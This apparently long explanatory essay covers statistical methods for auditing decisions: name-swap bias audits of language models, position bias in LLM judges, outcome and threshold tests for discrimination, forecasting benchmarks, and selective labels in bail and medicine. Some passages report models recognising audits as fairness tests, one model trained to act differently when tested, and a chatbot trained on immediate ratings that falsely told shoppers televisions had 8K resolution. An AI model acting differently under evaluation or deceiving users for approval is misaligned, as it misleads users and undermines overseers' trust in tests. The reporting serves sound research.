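| 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.33 to 0.62 |

The estimates follow the planted values, but the first two intervals include zero. So the audit could detect a large disparity but might well miss a small one.

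The researchers also calculated a detection floor, the smallest true effect that an audit would detect 80% of the time. It is about 2.8 times the standard error, which measures how much an estimate would vary across repeated audits. For the ranking of job applicants, the standard error was 0.090 places, so the floor was about 0.25 places. An earlier study of charity appeals reported a penalty of 0.067 places for Asian claimants. The hiring audit would probably have missed a penalty of that size, so the researchers collected another 12,000 ranked applications, which reduced the standard error to 0.027 places.

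An equivalence test can then show that any remaining effect is small. The auditor chooses a margin in advance and checks whether the data rule out effects beyond it. Vohra and Ravikiran chose the published 0.067 places. Their combined estimate of the difference between Black and White applicants was 0.008 places, and the test uses a 90% interval, which extends 1.645 standard errors on either side:

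0.008 ± 1.645 × 0.027 = −0.036 to 0.052

The interval lies entirely within ±0.067, so a racial gap in the hiring rankings as large as the published one is unlikely. The far end of the interval, 0.052, is the equivalence bound. With the first sample alone, this bound was 0.174, too large to rule out a gap more than twice the published size. The researchers decided to collect more data after seeing the first estimate, which makes the result somewhat weaker than a test planned from the start. In lending and triage, the detection floors for rankings were 0.132 and 0.232 places, so the audit could easily have missed a penalty of 0.067.

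Small effects in the other direction are also possible. Black job applicants received ratings 0.047 points higher than White applicants with the same profiles, with a 95% interval from 0.002 to 0.092. This was one of the 36 comparisons that were not statistically significant after the correction.

Both hiring audits included Qwen3.5-397B. Gao and colleagues found that it favoured Black names by 1.04 percentage points in yes-or-no decisions. Vohra and Ravikiran found an average difference of 0.2 points in favour of White names across their five models, with an interval that included zero. An average over five models can hide a gap in one. The choice of cases may matter too, because a name can only change a decision that is already close, and 12 profiles may include few of those.

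An audit that finds a change still needs a baseline, because language models sometimes change their answers even when the prompt is identical. In the study by Young and Matthews, the model Ministral-3 changed its decision about strong opioids in 16% of pairs when the prompt was the same and in 19% when the patient's name was different. Without the 16% baseline, the 19% could look like serious bias. Across 17 models, none of their 1,386 comparisons between patients remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. They showed that differences in pain ratings were below one point on a ten-point scale, but in the smaller of their two studies they could not rule out differences of about 20 percentage points in opioid decisions.

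### When the model recognises the audit

A traditional audit shows the decider the same application under several names, which makes the purpose easy to guess. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models one profile under four names, the models gave all four applicants the same rank every time. The researchers then showed the models those requests in a new session and asked what their purpose was. The models identified a test of fairness or bias 100% of the time when choosing from a list, and 89% of the time in open-ended answers.

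The models also gave equal ranks every time when the four applications differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, and they called those comparisons fairness tests just as often. Their equal ranks in the race comparisons therefore don't show that they hid their preferences because they had recognised the test. Equal ranks are the natural answer for identical qualifications, so the researchers could learn almost nothing about race from these comparisons. They instead based their ranking results on groups of applications of differing quality, and balanced the names across many groups so that no single prompt looked like an audit. When the models answered in their own words, they called only 2% of these groups fairness tests.

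When given a list of options, the models chose "fairness test" for 70% of the disguised groups, but also for 74% of groups that contained no racial contrast at all, so listing the option seems to have suggested the answer. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with tests of whether models recognise evaluations in general. A question that works well on one model can do little better than chance on another.

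It is less clear how much recognising a test affects a model's behaviour. According to the summary of earlier work in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, so recognition can have an effect. Knecht and colleagues, however, found little effect on behaviour when reasoning models said they were being tested.

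### Swapping the order

The order in which a model sees the candidates should not matter either. In the disguised rankings, the applicant listed first gained 0.11 places on average. This was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest racial or gender effect, but the difference was too uncertain to establish that order mattered more.

Position bias is a particular problem for language models that judge other models' answers. Researchers can test for it by showing the judge answers A and B, then B and A. If the judge chooses the first answer both times, its preference between A and B has reversed. A judge that chose at random would pick the same position twice in half of all cases, and one that always chose the first answer would do so every time.

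*Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) tested four judges on 1,200 pairs each. When they had to choose one of the two, GPT-OSS-120b reversed its preference in 24% of pairs and DeepSeek-V3.1 in 53%, the lowest and highest rates among the four. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) found inconsistent verdicts on 25.3% of pairs for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and 76.2% for the older Llama 3 8B.

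The direction and strength of the bias vary between models. In *BayesJudge* (2026), swapping the order of the answers changed Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict in 908 cases. In 794 of these it chose whichever answer came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed its verdict in 142 cases and had a much weaker preference for the second answer. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the bias tends to be strongest when the answers are of similar quality. A judge that is reliable on easy comparisons may therefore be unreliable on close ones, where users most need its help.

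Some evaluators let the judge call two answers equal, so they have to decide how to count cases where it prefers one answer when the answers are shown in one order and calls them equal in the other. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* separates these cases from complete reversals. A judge that called every pair equal would be perfectly consistent but useless for choosing between answers.

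A common remedy is to ask in both orders and combine the verdicts, but this does not remove every effect of order. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) found that the order of the scores and criteria in a marking guide also influences judges. *Position Bias Undermines Preference Consistency in Listwise LLM-Based Reranking* (Bito, Ren and He, 2026) found that, when models rank longer lists, evening out how often each position benefits does not necessarily stabilize preferences between particular items.

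Labels can also affect a judge's scores. Betley and colleagues had coding agents grade answers that all came from one model but were labeled with the names of different models. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in Anthropic's Claude Code but not in OpenAI's Codex.

### Who decides that a detail is irrelevant?

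Whether a detail matters can depend on the exact question. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (Zheng, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of changing "The movie is good" to "The movie is excellent". A program that labels reviews as positive, neutral or negative should give both sentences the same label. But Cho and colleagues warn that if a program instead scores how positive a review is, a similar change, from "great" to "superb", may raise the score.

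Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026), in *Before a Human Reads the Name*, made 12 versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for each combination of two genders and six racial or ethnic groups. Five models estimated a salary for each version, first as an ordinary recruiter and then as a senior expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for the male versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

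The male and female versions also differed in wording. A man might be a "technical lead" where the matching woman was a "people manager". On 300 of the résumés, the researchers varied this wording separately from the name, title and pronouns, using four of the models. The male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations of model and role, while the male name, title and pronouns raised it in four. Most people would call the effect of the name a bias, but the effect of the wording is harder to judge because a technical lead and a people manager may do different jobs for different pay.

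Whether a name is relevant depends on what the model is supposed to estimate. Women still earn less than comparable men, so a model that predicts an applicant's actual salary might be more accurate if it took gender into account. A model that recommends what an employer should pay, however, ought to ignore gender. The invariance test detects the effect of gender in both cases, but somebody has to decide whether that effect is an error. For race and sex in hiring, anti-discrimination law has largely decided this.

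An auditor can also change a relevant detail by accident. Vohra and Ravikiran repeated part of their hiring audit with two reworded versions of the instructions, and applicants with Black names now appeared to score more than 0.4 points lower than those with White names. But the schedule for this part had paired Black names with weaker applications, which had averaged 2.96 points under the original instructions, against 3.39 for the applications paired with White names. When the researchers compared the same applications under the old and new instructions, the wording made almost no difference to the racial gap.

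### Invariant and wrong

Cho and colleagues had the correct answers to their source inputs, so they could measure what their tests missed. For the task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, the results were:

| | Relation held | Relation failed |
|---|---|---|
| First answer correct | 59% | 13% |
| First answer wrong | 23% | 6% |

The first answer was wrong in about 29% of tests, but the check missed roughly four-fifths of these errors because the answers before and after the change still had the expected relation. A model that misunderstands a sentence often misunderstands its paraphrase in the same way. The tests were better at exposing fragile answers. In 13% of cases, the model's first answer was right but its answer after the change failed the check, although some of these failures were false alarms.

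In Young and Matthews's first study, the smallest model, Llama 3.2 3B, gave each case the same pain rating whatever the patient's race or sex. In their second study, they compared its treatment decisions with a clinical expert's answers to 50 cases. The expert recommended a low dose of an opioid every time, but the model agreed in only 5% of its responses, because it nearly always chose the high dose. Using the same answer for all 50 patients is a crude standard, and a higher dose may have suited some of them. Changing the patient's race or sex could not have revealed the model's preference for high doses, because the model showed it for every group.

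## What do outcomes reveal about the decisions that led to them?

Following up patients could show whether a model tends to choose doses that are too high. But an outcome depends on luck as well as on the decision, so a checker has to work out how much of the outcome was due to the decision.

### Good decisions with bad results

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds no relevant information about the decision. Baron and Hershey demonstrated it in *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988) by having 20 undergraduates rate 15 medical decisions. In one case, chest pain had forced a 55-year-old man to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. The students were told to judge the thinking behind the decision, and they rated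 it from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when the man survived and −0.05 when he died, although the physician had the same information in both versions.

Seven of the eight students the researchers questioned afterwards said outcomes should not affect such ratings, but outcomes had affected theirs. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) replicated the effect with 692 people.

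The students might have imagined that the physician knew something more about the patient. Another of the 1988 experiments left less room for this by using a roulette wheel with known odds. A man could take $200 for certain or an 80% chance of $300, which is worth $240 on average. This time the scale ran from −30 to 30:

| His choice | What the wheel showed | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | He won $300 | 7.5 |
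| Gamble | He won nothing | −6.5 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have won | 9.3 |
| Certain $200 | The gamble would have lost | 15.1 |

Even the rating of the safe choice depended on a spin that made no difference to the man's winnings.

Outcomes can still be evidence about a decision, and Baron and Hershey don't deny this. If we don't know what the decider knew, a disaster is a reasonable hint that there were warning signs. Outcomes also help when similar decisions recur. Someone who draws many cards from an unfamiliar deck gradually learns what proportion are red, though one card reveals very little.

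### Telling skill from luck

Suppose 8% of patients die after an operation at one hospital and 12% at another, because the second hospital is worse at deciding who should have it. After ten operations at each, the first hospital has a 43% chance of no deaths and the second has a 28% chance. A record of no deaths is therefore only weak evidence of which hospital it came from.

To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the gap must be about 2.8 standard errors, as in the name audits of the previous section. The number of operations needed at each hospital is then

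2.8² × (0.08 × 0.92 + 0.12 × 0.88) / 0.04² ≈ 880

If the second hospital's death rate were 16%, about 255 operations at each hospital would be enough. Both figures assume that the two hospitals treat similar patients. A hospital that accepts sicker people may have more deaths even if it makes better decisions.

Small samples are common in forecasting too. Good Judgment sells predictions by superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. The day after the US elections in November 2026, its *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the superforecasters' forecasts for 16 races with prices on the betting site Polymarket. Alaska was still undecided. If Mary Peltola won there, the superforecasters' Brier score would be 0.086 and Polymarket's 0.101, where lower is better. If Dan Sullivan won, they would be 0.108 and 0.130. The superforecasters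 led in both cases, but the result of this one race could change either score by more than 0.015, which was their lead if Peltola won.

In Iowa, the superforecasters gave the eventual winner a 52% chance and Polymarket gave him 43%. Those forecasts are fairly close, but the difference in their squared errors, averaged over 16 races, accounts for about 0.006 of the 0.015 gap. The superforecasters were also more confident than Polymarket about the winning Democrats in Ohio and Michigan. A small national swing to the Republicans could have worsened the superforecasters' score in several races at once, so 16 races provide less evidence than 16 unrelated events would.

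### Becker's outcome test

With enough cases, outcomes can also reveal bias. The simplest way to look for bias in lending is a benchmark test, which compares how often a bank approves applicants from different groups. But if one group has lower incomes or more debt, a fair bank may approve its members less often, and an auditor rarely has all the information the bank had.

The economist Gary Becker proposed testing for discrimination in lending by comparing how often approved borrowers from two groups repay. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) explain the reasoning in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination*. If a bank applies the same standard to everyone, its borrowers in both groups should repay equally often, even if one group is less creditworthy overall. If minority borrowers repay more often, the bank may have been approving only exceptionally good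 minority applicants. This outcome test needs no data on refused applicants, who have no loan to repay.

For police searches, the test works the other way round. If searches of one group turn up drugs or weapons less often, officers may be searching that group on weaker evidence. In both settings, discrimination means applying a different threshold to each group. The test isn't designed to catch an officer who applies the same threshold to everyone but uses race to estimate who is likely to be carrying drugs, although the law forbids using race this way in most circumstances.

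### One threshold, two repayment rates

Suppose a bank approves everyone whose chance of repaying is 0.6 or more, whatever their group. The approved applicants are of two kinds:

| | Chance of repaying 0.65 | Chance of repaying 0.95 | Share who repay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 50% | 50% | 0.5 × 0.65 + 0.5 × 0.95 = 80% |
| Group B | 75% | 25% | 0.75 × 0.65 + 0.25 × 0.95 = 72.5% |

Suppose a bank applies the same threshold to two groups of loan applicants, and group A repays more often. The outcome test would wrongly suggest that the bank was stricter with group A. Average outcomes can differ between groups even when both face the same threshold, a problem called infra-marginality. It arises because the threshold affects only applicants close to it, while the repayment rate is an average that includes people far above it.

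The error can also hide discrimination or make it appear to run in the opposite direction. Simoiu and colleagues constructed two situations with the same search and success rates. In both, police search 71% of red drivers and find contraband in 39% of those searches, and they search 64% of blue drivers and find it in 44%. In the first situation, officers discriminate against red drivers, searching them when the chance of finding something is at least 30% but searching blue drivers only when it is at least 35%. In the second, they discriminate against blue drivers, with thresholds of 30% for red drivers and 25% for blue drivers. The rates still match because the blue drivers' risks are more spread out in the second situation.

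### Estimating the threshold itself

To get around this problem, Simoiu and colleagues developed the threshold test, which estimates the thresholds and the spread of risks together. They applied it to 4.5 million traffic stops by the 100 largest local police departments in North Carolina from 2009 to 2014. Their model of a stop has three steps:

1. The officer sees evidence that gives the driver some probability p of carrying contraband. The possible values of p follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve between 0 and 1, whose shape depends on the driver's race and the department.
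2. The officer searches the driver if p reaches the department's threshold for that race.
3. The search finds contraband with probability p.

Four racial groups and 100 departments make 400 combinations. Each has three unknowns: the threshold, the average risk and the spread of the risks. That makes 1,200 unknowns, but the records contain only 800 figures, a search rate and a success rate for each combination. The researchers therefore assumed that the average and the spread each combine a race effect that is the same in every department with a department effect that is the same for every race. This reduces the unknowns to 606.

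| Drivers | Search rate | Searches that found contraband | Estimated threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 32% | 15% |
| Black | 5.4% | 29% | 7% |
| Hispanic | 4.1% | 19% | 6% |
| Asian | 1.7% | 26% | 13% |

The thresholds suggest that officers searched Black and Hispanic drivers on weaker evidence than they required for White drivers. For Asian drivers, the outcome test alone would also have suggested discrimination, but the threshold for searching them was close to the one for White drivers.

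In Raleigh, the two methods gave opposite results. Officers found contraband in 16% of searches of Black drivers and 13% of searches of White drivers, which looks like discrimination against White drivers. But the threshold test estimated a lower search threshold for Black drivers (6%) than for White drivers (9%). A likely reason is that Black drivers more often had contraband in plain view, since stops of Black drivers were three times as likely to lead to a search based on something suspicious an officer had seen. Searches where contraband was in plain view would raise the success rate without changing the threshold.

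As a check, Simoiu and colleagues replaced race with the day of the week and then with the season, neither of which should matter much, and found only small differences. They couldn't rule out every innocent explanation. For example, officers may search more readily when they suspect cocaine than when they suspect marijuana, and the records don't show which drug they suspected.

### A simpler test with a proof

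Goel later returned to the problem with Gaebler. In *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024), they object that the threshold test is sensitive to the exact form of its model and that the data alone don't determine its estimates. Their robust test combines the two older tests. It reports discrimination against a group of loan applicants only if the bank approves that group less often and its approved members repay more often.

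The test assumes the monotone likelihood ratio property, which means that if we order all applicants by their chance of repaying, the share who belong to a given group does not switch between rising and falling. One group then has a better chance of repaying overall.

If the records show that group B has both a lower approval rate and a higher repayment rate than group A, the bank must be holding B to a higher threshold. Without a higher threshold, B could not have both. If B's applicants had the better chances of repaying, the bank would approve B at least as often as A, and a lower threshold for B would only add approvals. If A's applicants had the better chances, B's borrowers would repay no more often than A's, and a lower threshold for B would only add riskier borrowers.

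The earlier example shows why the assumption matters. The two cases below add the refused applicants in different ways, but all of these applicants have a 0.30 chance of repaying, and the threshold is still 0.6 for everyone.

| | A, first version | B, first version | A, second version | B, second version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance 0.30 | 40% | 60% | 60% | 40% |
| Chance 0.65 | 30% | 30% | 20% | 45% |
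| Chance 0.95 | 30% | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| Approved | 60% | 40% | 40% | 60% |
| Repaid, if approved | 80% | 72.5% | 80% | 72.5% |

In the first version, A's share relative to B's rises steadily with the chance of repaying, so the assumption holds. The bank approves A more often and A repays more often, so the robust test is inconclusive. In the second version, A's relative share falls and then rises, because A has more people at both extremes. The bank now approves A less often, and the test wrongly indicates discrimination against A.

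Gaebler and Goel examined data on loan applicants, law students, defendants and people stopped by the police, and found that the assumption held approximately in all four. They had to estimate the risks from incomplete records, so this evidence is not conclusive. In simulations based on the same data, the test was nearly always right when it indicated discrimination. The test is most likely to fail when deciders can judge risk much more easily in one group than in another. A lender could create such a difference by ignoring useful information about one group's creditworthiness.

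They then applied the robust test to 2.8 million stops made in 2022 by 56 California police agencies. It indicated discrimination in searches of Black people at 33 agencies and of Hispanic people at 32, and was inconclusive for nearly all the others. The outcome test alone suggested that about a third of the agencies had searched White people on weaker evidence than Black people, which conflicts with most other research on American policing. An inconclusive result on the robust test may mean equal treatment or undetected discrimination. The test would be inconclusive in Raleigh, for instance, where officers searched Black drivers more often and more successfully.

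### Scoring language models after the event

A language model can answer thousands of questions about the future, so evaluators can collect many outcomes fairly quickly. ForecastBench, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, includes only questions about events whose outcomes are still unknown, so models can't have seen the answers in training, as Epoch AI notes. The questions come from prediction markets and from data such as stock prices.

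*How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, still found superforecasters ahead of every model. By July 2026, the accuracy of several systems was statistically indistinguishable from that of superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters on the market questions.

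The superforecasters had made their predictions in 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that they had worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although superforecasters do better in teams. Metaculus, a forecasting platform, uses new human forecasts in each tournament. Its latest results, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, December 1, 2026), report that ten professional forecasters beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a difference that chance could easily explain. In the second quarter of 2025, the professionals had won by 20.03 points.

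A good score doesn't show where the skill came from. ForecastBench gives forecasters a recent market price for each market question, and they could repeat it as their forecast. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of 527 entries, found that 442 did significantly worse than the market price on the day forecasts were due. That price was ten days newer than the one in the prompt, but 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard scored no better than they would have by repeating the older price.

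The organisers' own test models scored 51.5 on the benchmark's index without the price in their prompt and 68.1 with it. Always answering 50% scores 50, so most of the models' apparent forecasting skill came from the price. Repeating the price scores 70.93, which is higher than the models scored with it.

Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters beat the newer price by a margin that would be significant in a single test. With so many entries, chance alone could produce about two such results. But others had singled out these two before Dominus made the comparison, so luck is a less likely explanation.

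Evaluators can save time by testing models on past events, but a model with web search may find the answers online. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of claims that AI had matched superforecasters, describes a system that scored 0.108 on old ForecastBench questions, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. Its developers acknowledged that some search results might have leaked answers. They also tested it on 64 markets that were still open, but said these were too few to distinguish its performance from the market's.

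### Feedback given in hindsight

People can also use outcomes to check advice. Developers often train language models on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback. People usually give these ratings right after reading an answer, before acting on it.

Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, trained chatbots to advise shoppers who had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, but could not see all the products' features. Another language model played the shoppers and rated the chatbots. One chatbot learned from ratings given right after the conversation, and the other from ratings given after the shopper had decided whether to buy and, if they bought, had found out whether the product met their requirement. With immediate ratings, satisfaction rose during training while the shoppers' results got worse. In one conversation,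 that chatbot claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution when neither did.

The researchers then tested both kinds of chatbot on 200 people and scored how well each person did. Buying nothing scored 0, and buying an unsuitable product scored −1. Buying a suitable product scored the lowest price of any suitable product divided by the price paid.

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
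|---|---|---|
| Rating right after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Actual benefit (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The immediate ratings were almost the same, so no one could have told from them that one chatbot was misleading people. A shopper's expectations depend partly on what the chatbot has said, so the chatbot can get a higher rating by raising those expectations.

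The training used simulated outcomes. Liang and colleagues argue that these can be enough, because the simulated result of a purchase does not depend on what the chatbot claimed about the product. Even if the simulation is inaccurate, a false claim no longer helps the chatbot. But errors in the simulation can still teach the chatbot to recommend the wrong things, so a simulation cannot replace real outcomes for checking whether the advice is good. In the shop, the outcome was only whether a product had a certain feature. The researchers expect advice with long-term consequences to need more elaborate simulations.

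### How long to wait, and for what

A checker who looks too early may see only part of the outcome. In Baron and Hershey's heart case, nearly all the deaths from surgery would occur within weeks, but the five extra years of life would take more than a decade to observe. After a month, the operation would look like a mistake even if it was worth the risk.

Outcomes can take years to arrive. By August 2026, only 57 of the 90 market questions that the superforecasters had answered in July 2024 had resolved. A language model may be obsolete before anyone can score its long-range forecasts, and skill at predicting next month may not carry over to the next decade. Some forecasts, including conditional ones, can never be fully scored. If a model predicts how a Democratic victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash, we can observe the market only after the election result that actually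 occurs. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, says that AI now equals or beats the best people on ordinary questions, but lists conditional ones as a remaining challenge.

What a test finds can also depend on which outcome it uses. A bail tool can predict missed court dates or new arrests, but arrests depend on where the police patrol as well as on what defendants do. A hospital's spending on a patient is easier to measure than how ill the patient is, but it is not a direct measure of illness.

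Suppose a lender earns $200 when a borrower repays and loses $300 when one defaults. It breaks even when the chance of repayment is 0.6, because 0.6 × 200 = 0.4 × 300. On another type of loan it also earns $200 but loses $600 on a default, so it needs a chance of 0.75 to break even. If one group mostly applies for the second type, its approved members may well repay more often, and an outcome test based on repayment would suggest that the lender discriminates against that group. Yet the lender holds everyone to the same standard of expected profit. Gaebler and Goel's proof also covers outcomes measured in money, so an auditor could run their test on repayment or profit, but would first have to decide whether the lender is entitled to set its standard by profit.

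## What if the decision hides its own outcome?

An auditor can measure repayment or profit only for loans that the lender made. That is enough for the outcome test, but judging whether the refusals were right would require knowing how loans to the refused applicants would have turned out, and the refusals prevented anyone from finding out. Researchers call this problem selective labels, because the decision selects which cases get a label, meaning a recorded outcome.

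Medicine has the same problem. Doctors often confirm a disease only in patients they chose to test further, which can distort estimates of how accurate a diagnosis is. Medical researchers have long studied this as verification bias, according to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026). After a cardiac arrest, doctors may end treatment because they expect no recovery, so nobody learns whether the patient would have recovered. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) fills such gaps with experts' opinions about what would have happened. Those opinions may be the best evidence available, but they are the same kind of judgement the check was supposed to test.

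### What released defendants can't show

A judge may release a defendant for reasons that are missing from the record, such as how the defendant behaves in the courtroom. Take 1,000 invented defendants whom a tool has labelled as high or low risk:

| Tool's label | Released | Missed court | Jailed | Would have missed court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 50 | 10 | 250 | 140 |
| Low risk | 600 | 25 | 100 | 75 |

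An auditor cannot see the last column. Among the 650 released defendants, the tool was right about 10 high-risk people who missed court and 575 low-risk people who appeared, so it looks 90% accurate. Among the 350 in jail, it was right about only 140 + 25 = 165, or 47%. Its accuracy for all 1,000 is 75%.

The high-risk label, on the other hand, looks less accurate than it is. Half of all defendants with that label would have missed court if released, but only 20% of those actually released did, because the judges had released the ones who seemed reliable in person.

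A common fix is to assume that jailed defendants would have behaved like released defendants with the same label. In this example, that assumption gives an estimate of 89 missed court dates if everyone were released, but the true number is 250. Collecting more records of the same kind would not help, because the judges knew something that the records leave out.

### Contraction

Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017), in *The Selective Labels Problem*, proposed a way to compare an algorithm with judges without guessing any missing outcomes. It uses the fact that some judges are more lenient than others. If courts assign cases at random, a lenient judge and a strict judge see similar defendants, but the lenient judge releases more of them, so more of their outcomes are visible. The method is called contraction because it shrinks the lenient judge's group of released defendants:

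1. Take all the cases of the most lenient judge.
2. Leave in jail everyone whom that judge jailed.
3. Rank the released defendants by the algorithm's prediction of their risk.
4. Move the riskiest to jail, on paper, until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
5. Count how many of the remaining defendants missed court, and compare this with the stricter judge's results.

Suppose each judge hears 1,000 cases. The lenient judge releases 900 defendants, of whom 135 miss court, and the strict judge releases 800, of whom 110 miss court. To match the strict judge's 800 releases, the algorithm must jail 100 of the defendants the lenient judge released. If 45 of those 100 had missed court, 90 of the remaining 800 missed court, fewer than the strict judge's 110. Picking the 100 at random would have left about 120, so the strict judge did slightly better than chance but worse than the algorithm.

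Contraction requires no guesses about outcomes, because it only moves people from release to jail, and someone in jail can't miss a court date. For the same reason, it can't show what would happen if the algorithm released someone whom the most lenient judge had jailed. If that judge releases only half of defendants, contraction can't test an algorithm that releases more. The comparison is also noisy if the judge heard few cases.

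### New York's judges and an algorithm

The same researchers used this approach in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2017), a study of 758,027 defendants arrested in New York City between 2008 and 2013. State law requires judges there to consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court, so the researchers trained an algorithm on released defendants to predict that risk, then tested it on cases not used in training.

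The judges released 73.6% of defendants overall, and 48.5% of the 1% whom the algorithm rated riskiest. Of those released from that 1%, 56.3% missed court. The judges may have misjudged the risk, or they may have known it and still thought jail too harsh. If they knew it, we would expect stricter judges to start by jailing the riskiest people whom lenient judges release.

Nobody had assigned the cases by lottery, but which judge heard a case depended on who was working that day. Within the same courthouse, month and day of the week, the defendants' recorded characteristics did not vary systematically with the leniency of the judge. Kleinberg and colleagues divided the judges into fifths by leniency. The most lenient fifth released 82.9% of defendants, and the researchers compared the stricter judges with what the algorithm could do from that starting point:

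| | Second most lenient fifth: extra jailed | Fall in missed court dates | Average of all four stricter fifths: extra jailed | Fall in missed court dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 6.6 points | 9.9% | 13.0 points | 18.7% |
| Algorithm, jailing as many | 6.6 points | 20.1% | 13.0 points | 32.9% |
| Algorithm, same fall | 2.8 points | 9.9% | 6.3 points | 18.7% |

The second fifth could have taken all their extra jailings from the riskiest 12% of defendants. Only a third came from there.

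The algorithm starts with the lenient judges' choices, so its results may partly reflect an unusual ability among those judges to notice signs that the record leaves out. If so, the people they released should have missed court less often than people with similar records whom stricter judges released. Kleinberg and colleagues trained a second model only on defendants released by the lenient judges. It predicted the behaviour of the stricter judges' released defendants well, which is evidence against this explanation.

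Their best-known result needs a stronger assumption, that jailed defendants would have behaved like released ones with similar records. If the algorithm ranked everyone and also released people whom the judges had jailed, the city could have had 24.7% fewer missed court dates with the same number in jail, or 42% fewer people in jail with the same number of missed dates. The researchers note that the assumption could fail if, for example, judges see a gang tattoo that the algorithm can't. They therefore tried the worst case, in which everyone jailed by the most lenient judges would have missed court. About 58% of the first gain and 44% of the second remained, leaving roughly 14% fewer missed dates and 19% fewer people in jail. Most of the first gain came from jailing high-risk people whom judges had released, whose outcomes were on record.

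Even the worst case assumes that judges would follow the algorithm, and the overrides studied by Angelova and colleagues make that doubtful. It also assumes that missed court dates are the right measure, but judges may care about other crimes too. An algorithm trained only on missed dates would, however, also have reduced new arrests by an estimated 11.1%.

### Radiologists who diagnose more and miss more

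Strict and lenient deciders can differ in more than where they set the bar. Chan, Gentzkow and Yu (2022) showed this in *Selection with Variation in Diagnostic Skill*, a study of chest X-rays at American veterans' hospitals, where the radiologist on duty decides whether a patient has pneumonia. Treatment makes it hard to tell afterwards whether a diagnosed patient had the disease, but a patient with a missed case often comes back. The researchers counted a miss when a patient left without a diagnosis and received one within ten days.

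As in New York, they treated the assignment of cases as close to random, after allowing for the hospital and the time. A patient's chance of a pneumonia diagnosis was 8.9% with a radiologist at the 10th percentile of diagnosis rates and 12.3% with one at the 90th. Radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, whereas they would have missed fewer if all radiologists were equally skilled. The researchers suggest that less skilled radiologists diagnose pneumonia more readily because they know that a missed case is worse than a false alarm. In their statistical model, differences in skill account for 39% of the variation in diagnoses. That figure depends on the form of the model, but the pattern of more diagnoses and more misses appears in the data without the model.

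Such differences can ruin a simple comparison of strict and lenient deciders. *Symmetry, presumptions, and the judges design* gives an example with 600 negligent and 400 diligent people in each judge's court. One judge finds 570 of the negligent and 20 of the diligent liable, and another finds 330 and 180. The first judge finds 80 more people liable in total, but this is the net result of finding 240 more of the negligent liable and 160 fewer of the diligent.

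Suppose a finding of liability has no effect on negligent people but raises a diligent person's chance of future negligence from 10% to 20%. The first court's decisions will then lead to 16 fewer cases of future negligence. A researcher who divided 16 by 80 would conclude that each finding of liability prevents a fifth of a case, when no finding prevents any. To credit the algorithm with the gain, Kleinberg and colleagues needed lenient judges to be no better than strict ones at using information missing from the record, though they did not need the judges to rank defendants in the same order.

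### Setting limits on what is missing

An auditor can calculate how much the missing outcomes could matter without guessing them. In the contraction example, the lenient judge released 900 of 1,000 defendants, and 135 missed court. If the judge had released everyone, between 135 and 235 would have missed court, depending on how many of the 100 jailed defendants did. The strict judge's figures give a wider range, from 110 to 310.

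With random assignment, both ranges describe the same population, so apart from chance the true rate must lie in both. Here the overlap is the lenient judge's range, 13.5% to 23.5%. Without random assignment, the strict judge might have faced riskier defendants, and the auditor couldn't combine the ranges. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2020), in *Measuring Racial Discrimination in Algorithms*, extrapolate from real judges to an imaginary one who releases everyone. In the example, 13.75% of the defendants released by the strict judge missed court, as did 15% of those released by the lenient judge. A straight line through these points reaches 16.25% at a release rate of 100%. This estimate is far more precise than the range, but the data don't guarantee that the line stays straight.

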